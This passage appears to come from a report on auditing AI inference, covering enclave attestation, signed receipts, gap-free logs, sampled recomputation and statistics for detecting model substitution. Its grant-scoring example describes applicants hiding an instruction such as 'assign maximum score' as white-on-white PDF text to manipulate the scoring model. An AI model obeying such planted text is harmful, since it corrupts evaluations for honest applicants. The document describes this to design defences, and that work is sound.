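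Ansari also writes that Anthropic and OpenAI "do not document confidential inference". This is correct for Anthropic only if it refers to products, because the company had published its design for confidential inference 15 months earlier. The claim became outdated for OpenAI 19 days later, when the company introduced Private Inference. OpenAI went from announcement to customer tests in two months, which supports the near-term rating.

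Certificates that tie each answer to its input, the weights and the enclave get a lower rating, "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years. That estimate looks too pessimistic outside the four companies in the study. NEAR AI and Phala already issue receipts for requests and answers, and Duddu and He's prototype also covers the weights. No service yet does all of this for a large closed model under heavy traffic.

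Regulators who care about location have even less evidence. Anthropic lets customers set a region for processing, but Ansari points out that the providers' regional records show where a service admitted and routed a request, not which hardware ran it. The ratings also assume that the company cooperates. Ansari finds none of the 20 methods adequate against a state that has advanced capabilities and runs the models itself.

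### A grant application and its appeal

Bicakci works out what an outside auditor would receive in the case of a public agency that uses a language model to help its reviewers score grant proposals. The agency keeps the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model. But a rejected applicant wants to know that the agency used the declared model and rules on the proposal as submitted.

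For each proposal, the system produces a signed record with five parts:

- a hash of the file the applicant submitted
- a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model received
- a measurement of the model and scoring rules
- the time
- the model's evaluation

An appeals board can check the first hash against the applicant's own copy, and the measurement against the version the agency declared, without revealing the scoring rules to the applicant.

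The clean-up step is there because applicants may try to cheat, for example by hiding an instruction such as "assign maximum score" in a PDF as white text on a white background. The system removes hidden material and lists anything suspicious in a report that becomes part of the record. But this step runs outside the enclave, so the attestation can't show that the agency did it honestly. To rule out that the agency dropped a page, for example, the board would have to run the same clean-up program on the applicant's file and check that the result has the second hash.

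Bicakci says that none of this shows that a score is fair. Language models can also give different scores to the same proposal, so an agency that wants to reject an applicant could run the model several times and submit only the worst result. If a proposal passes 70% of the time, five runs have an 83% chance of producing at least one failure. The record of that failure would be genuine, so the board would need to know about the other four runs to catch this.

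### Showing that a log leaves nothing out

The enclave can number its receipts in sequence and include in each one a hash of the previous receipt, so a missing receipt leaves a visible gap. If five runs produced receipts 41 to 45 and the agency handed over only number 44, the board could ask for the rest.

Numbering works for one enclave that runs without interruption. An operator has several ways around it:

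| What the operator did | What the numbering shows | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a receipt | A gap | The numbering itself |
| Restarted the enclave from an old copy | A second series that looks complete | A public log that already contains the original receipts |
| Ran another enclave and withheld its log | Nothing wrong | A keyserver's list of every enclave that received a key |
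| Sent requests to an ordinary server | Nothing wrong | Records that customers kept |

If no enclave can read requests without keys from the keyserver in Anthropic's design, an auditor could use the keyserver's records to find every enclave whose log they should request. The keyserver would have to belong to someone other than the company under audit, because the company could otherwise leave enclaves out of the records.

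The last row repeats the original example, in which the enclave would produce 700 receipts numbered without a gap. Those receipts would account for every request the enclave handled, but not for requests the service handled elsewhere. The company's bills might show 1,000 requests, but they aren't independent evidence because the company writes them itself.

Customers have independent evidence of what they sent, so an auditor could collect random requests from them and look for each in the log. As in the original example, about ten requests would probably expose a gateway that diverts 30% of them. If the gateway diverted only 1%, the auditor would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one missing. The customers have to choose the sample after the company has published a hash of its log. Otherwise the company could add the missing entries once it learned which requests the auditor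 was checking.

### Running some of the requests again

A complete log can still contain false entries, for instance if the program that signs them is faulty. An auditor with access to the weights can check for false entries by recomputing some of the answers on a separate verification server. The auditor picks log entries at random, obtains the prompts and answers, confirms that they match the logged hashes, and runs the recorded model on the prompts with the recorded settings.

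The new answers won't always match word for word, even when everyone is honest. GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on which other requests they process at the same time. When two words are almost equally likely, this can change the model's choice, and everything after that word may then differ. It is better for the verification server to score each word of the original answer, as API-TAIL does. This is also faster, because the server can check many positions at once instead of writing the answer one word at a time.

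Suppose a company uses a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, and the check detects 90% of those. Each sampled answer has a 0.9% chance of exposing the company, so about 330 samples give a 95% chance of at least one detection. For a service with a million requests a day, that is 0.03% of the daily traffic. But false alarms limit what one detection proves. If the check wrongly flags one honest answer in 1,000, it has a 28% chance of flagging at least one of 330 honest answers. The auditor should therefore consider how many answers were flagged, and take more samples before accusing anyone.

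Like API-TAIL, recomputation finds nothing wrong if the right model ran on an unprotected server.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory replace sampling, because each answer would come with a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that using these proofs slows a model by several orders of magnitude. If the slowdown were 1,000-fold, a two-second answer would take more than half an hour. Bicakci rejects such proofs in grant evaluation for the same reason.

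The verification server needs two things that the parties want to keep secret, the company's weights and the customers' prompts. It could run in its own enclave, with code that the company and the auditor have both reviewed, and report only whether each answer passed. Someone must also have saved the prompts. When a provider stores its users' conversations, outsiders can sometimes force it to hand them over. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes a lawsuit by the New York Times that compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. Under zero data retention with customer-controlled storage, the provider has no readable copy to give an auditor. The lawyer's firm would itself have to save the contract and the answer, and agree to let the verification server read them.
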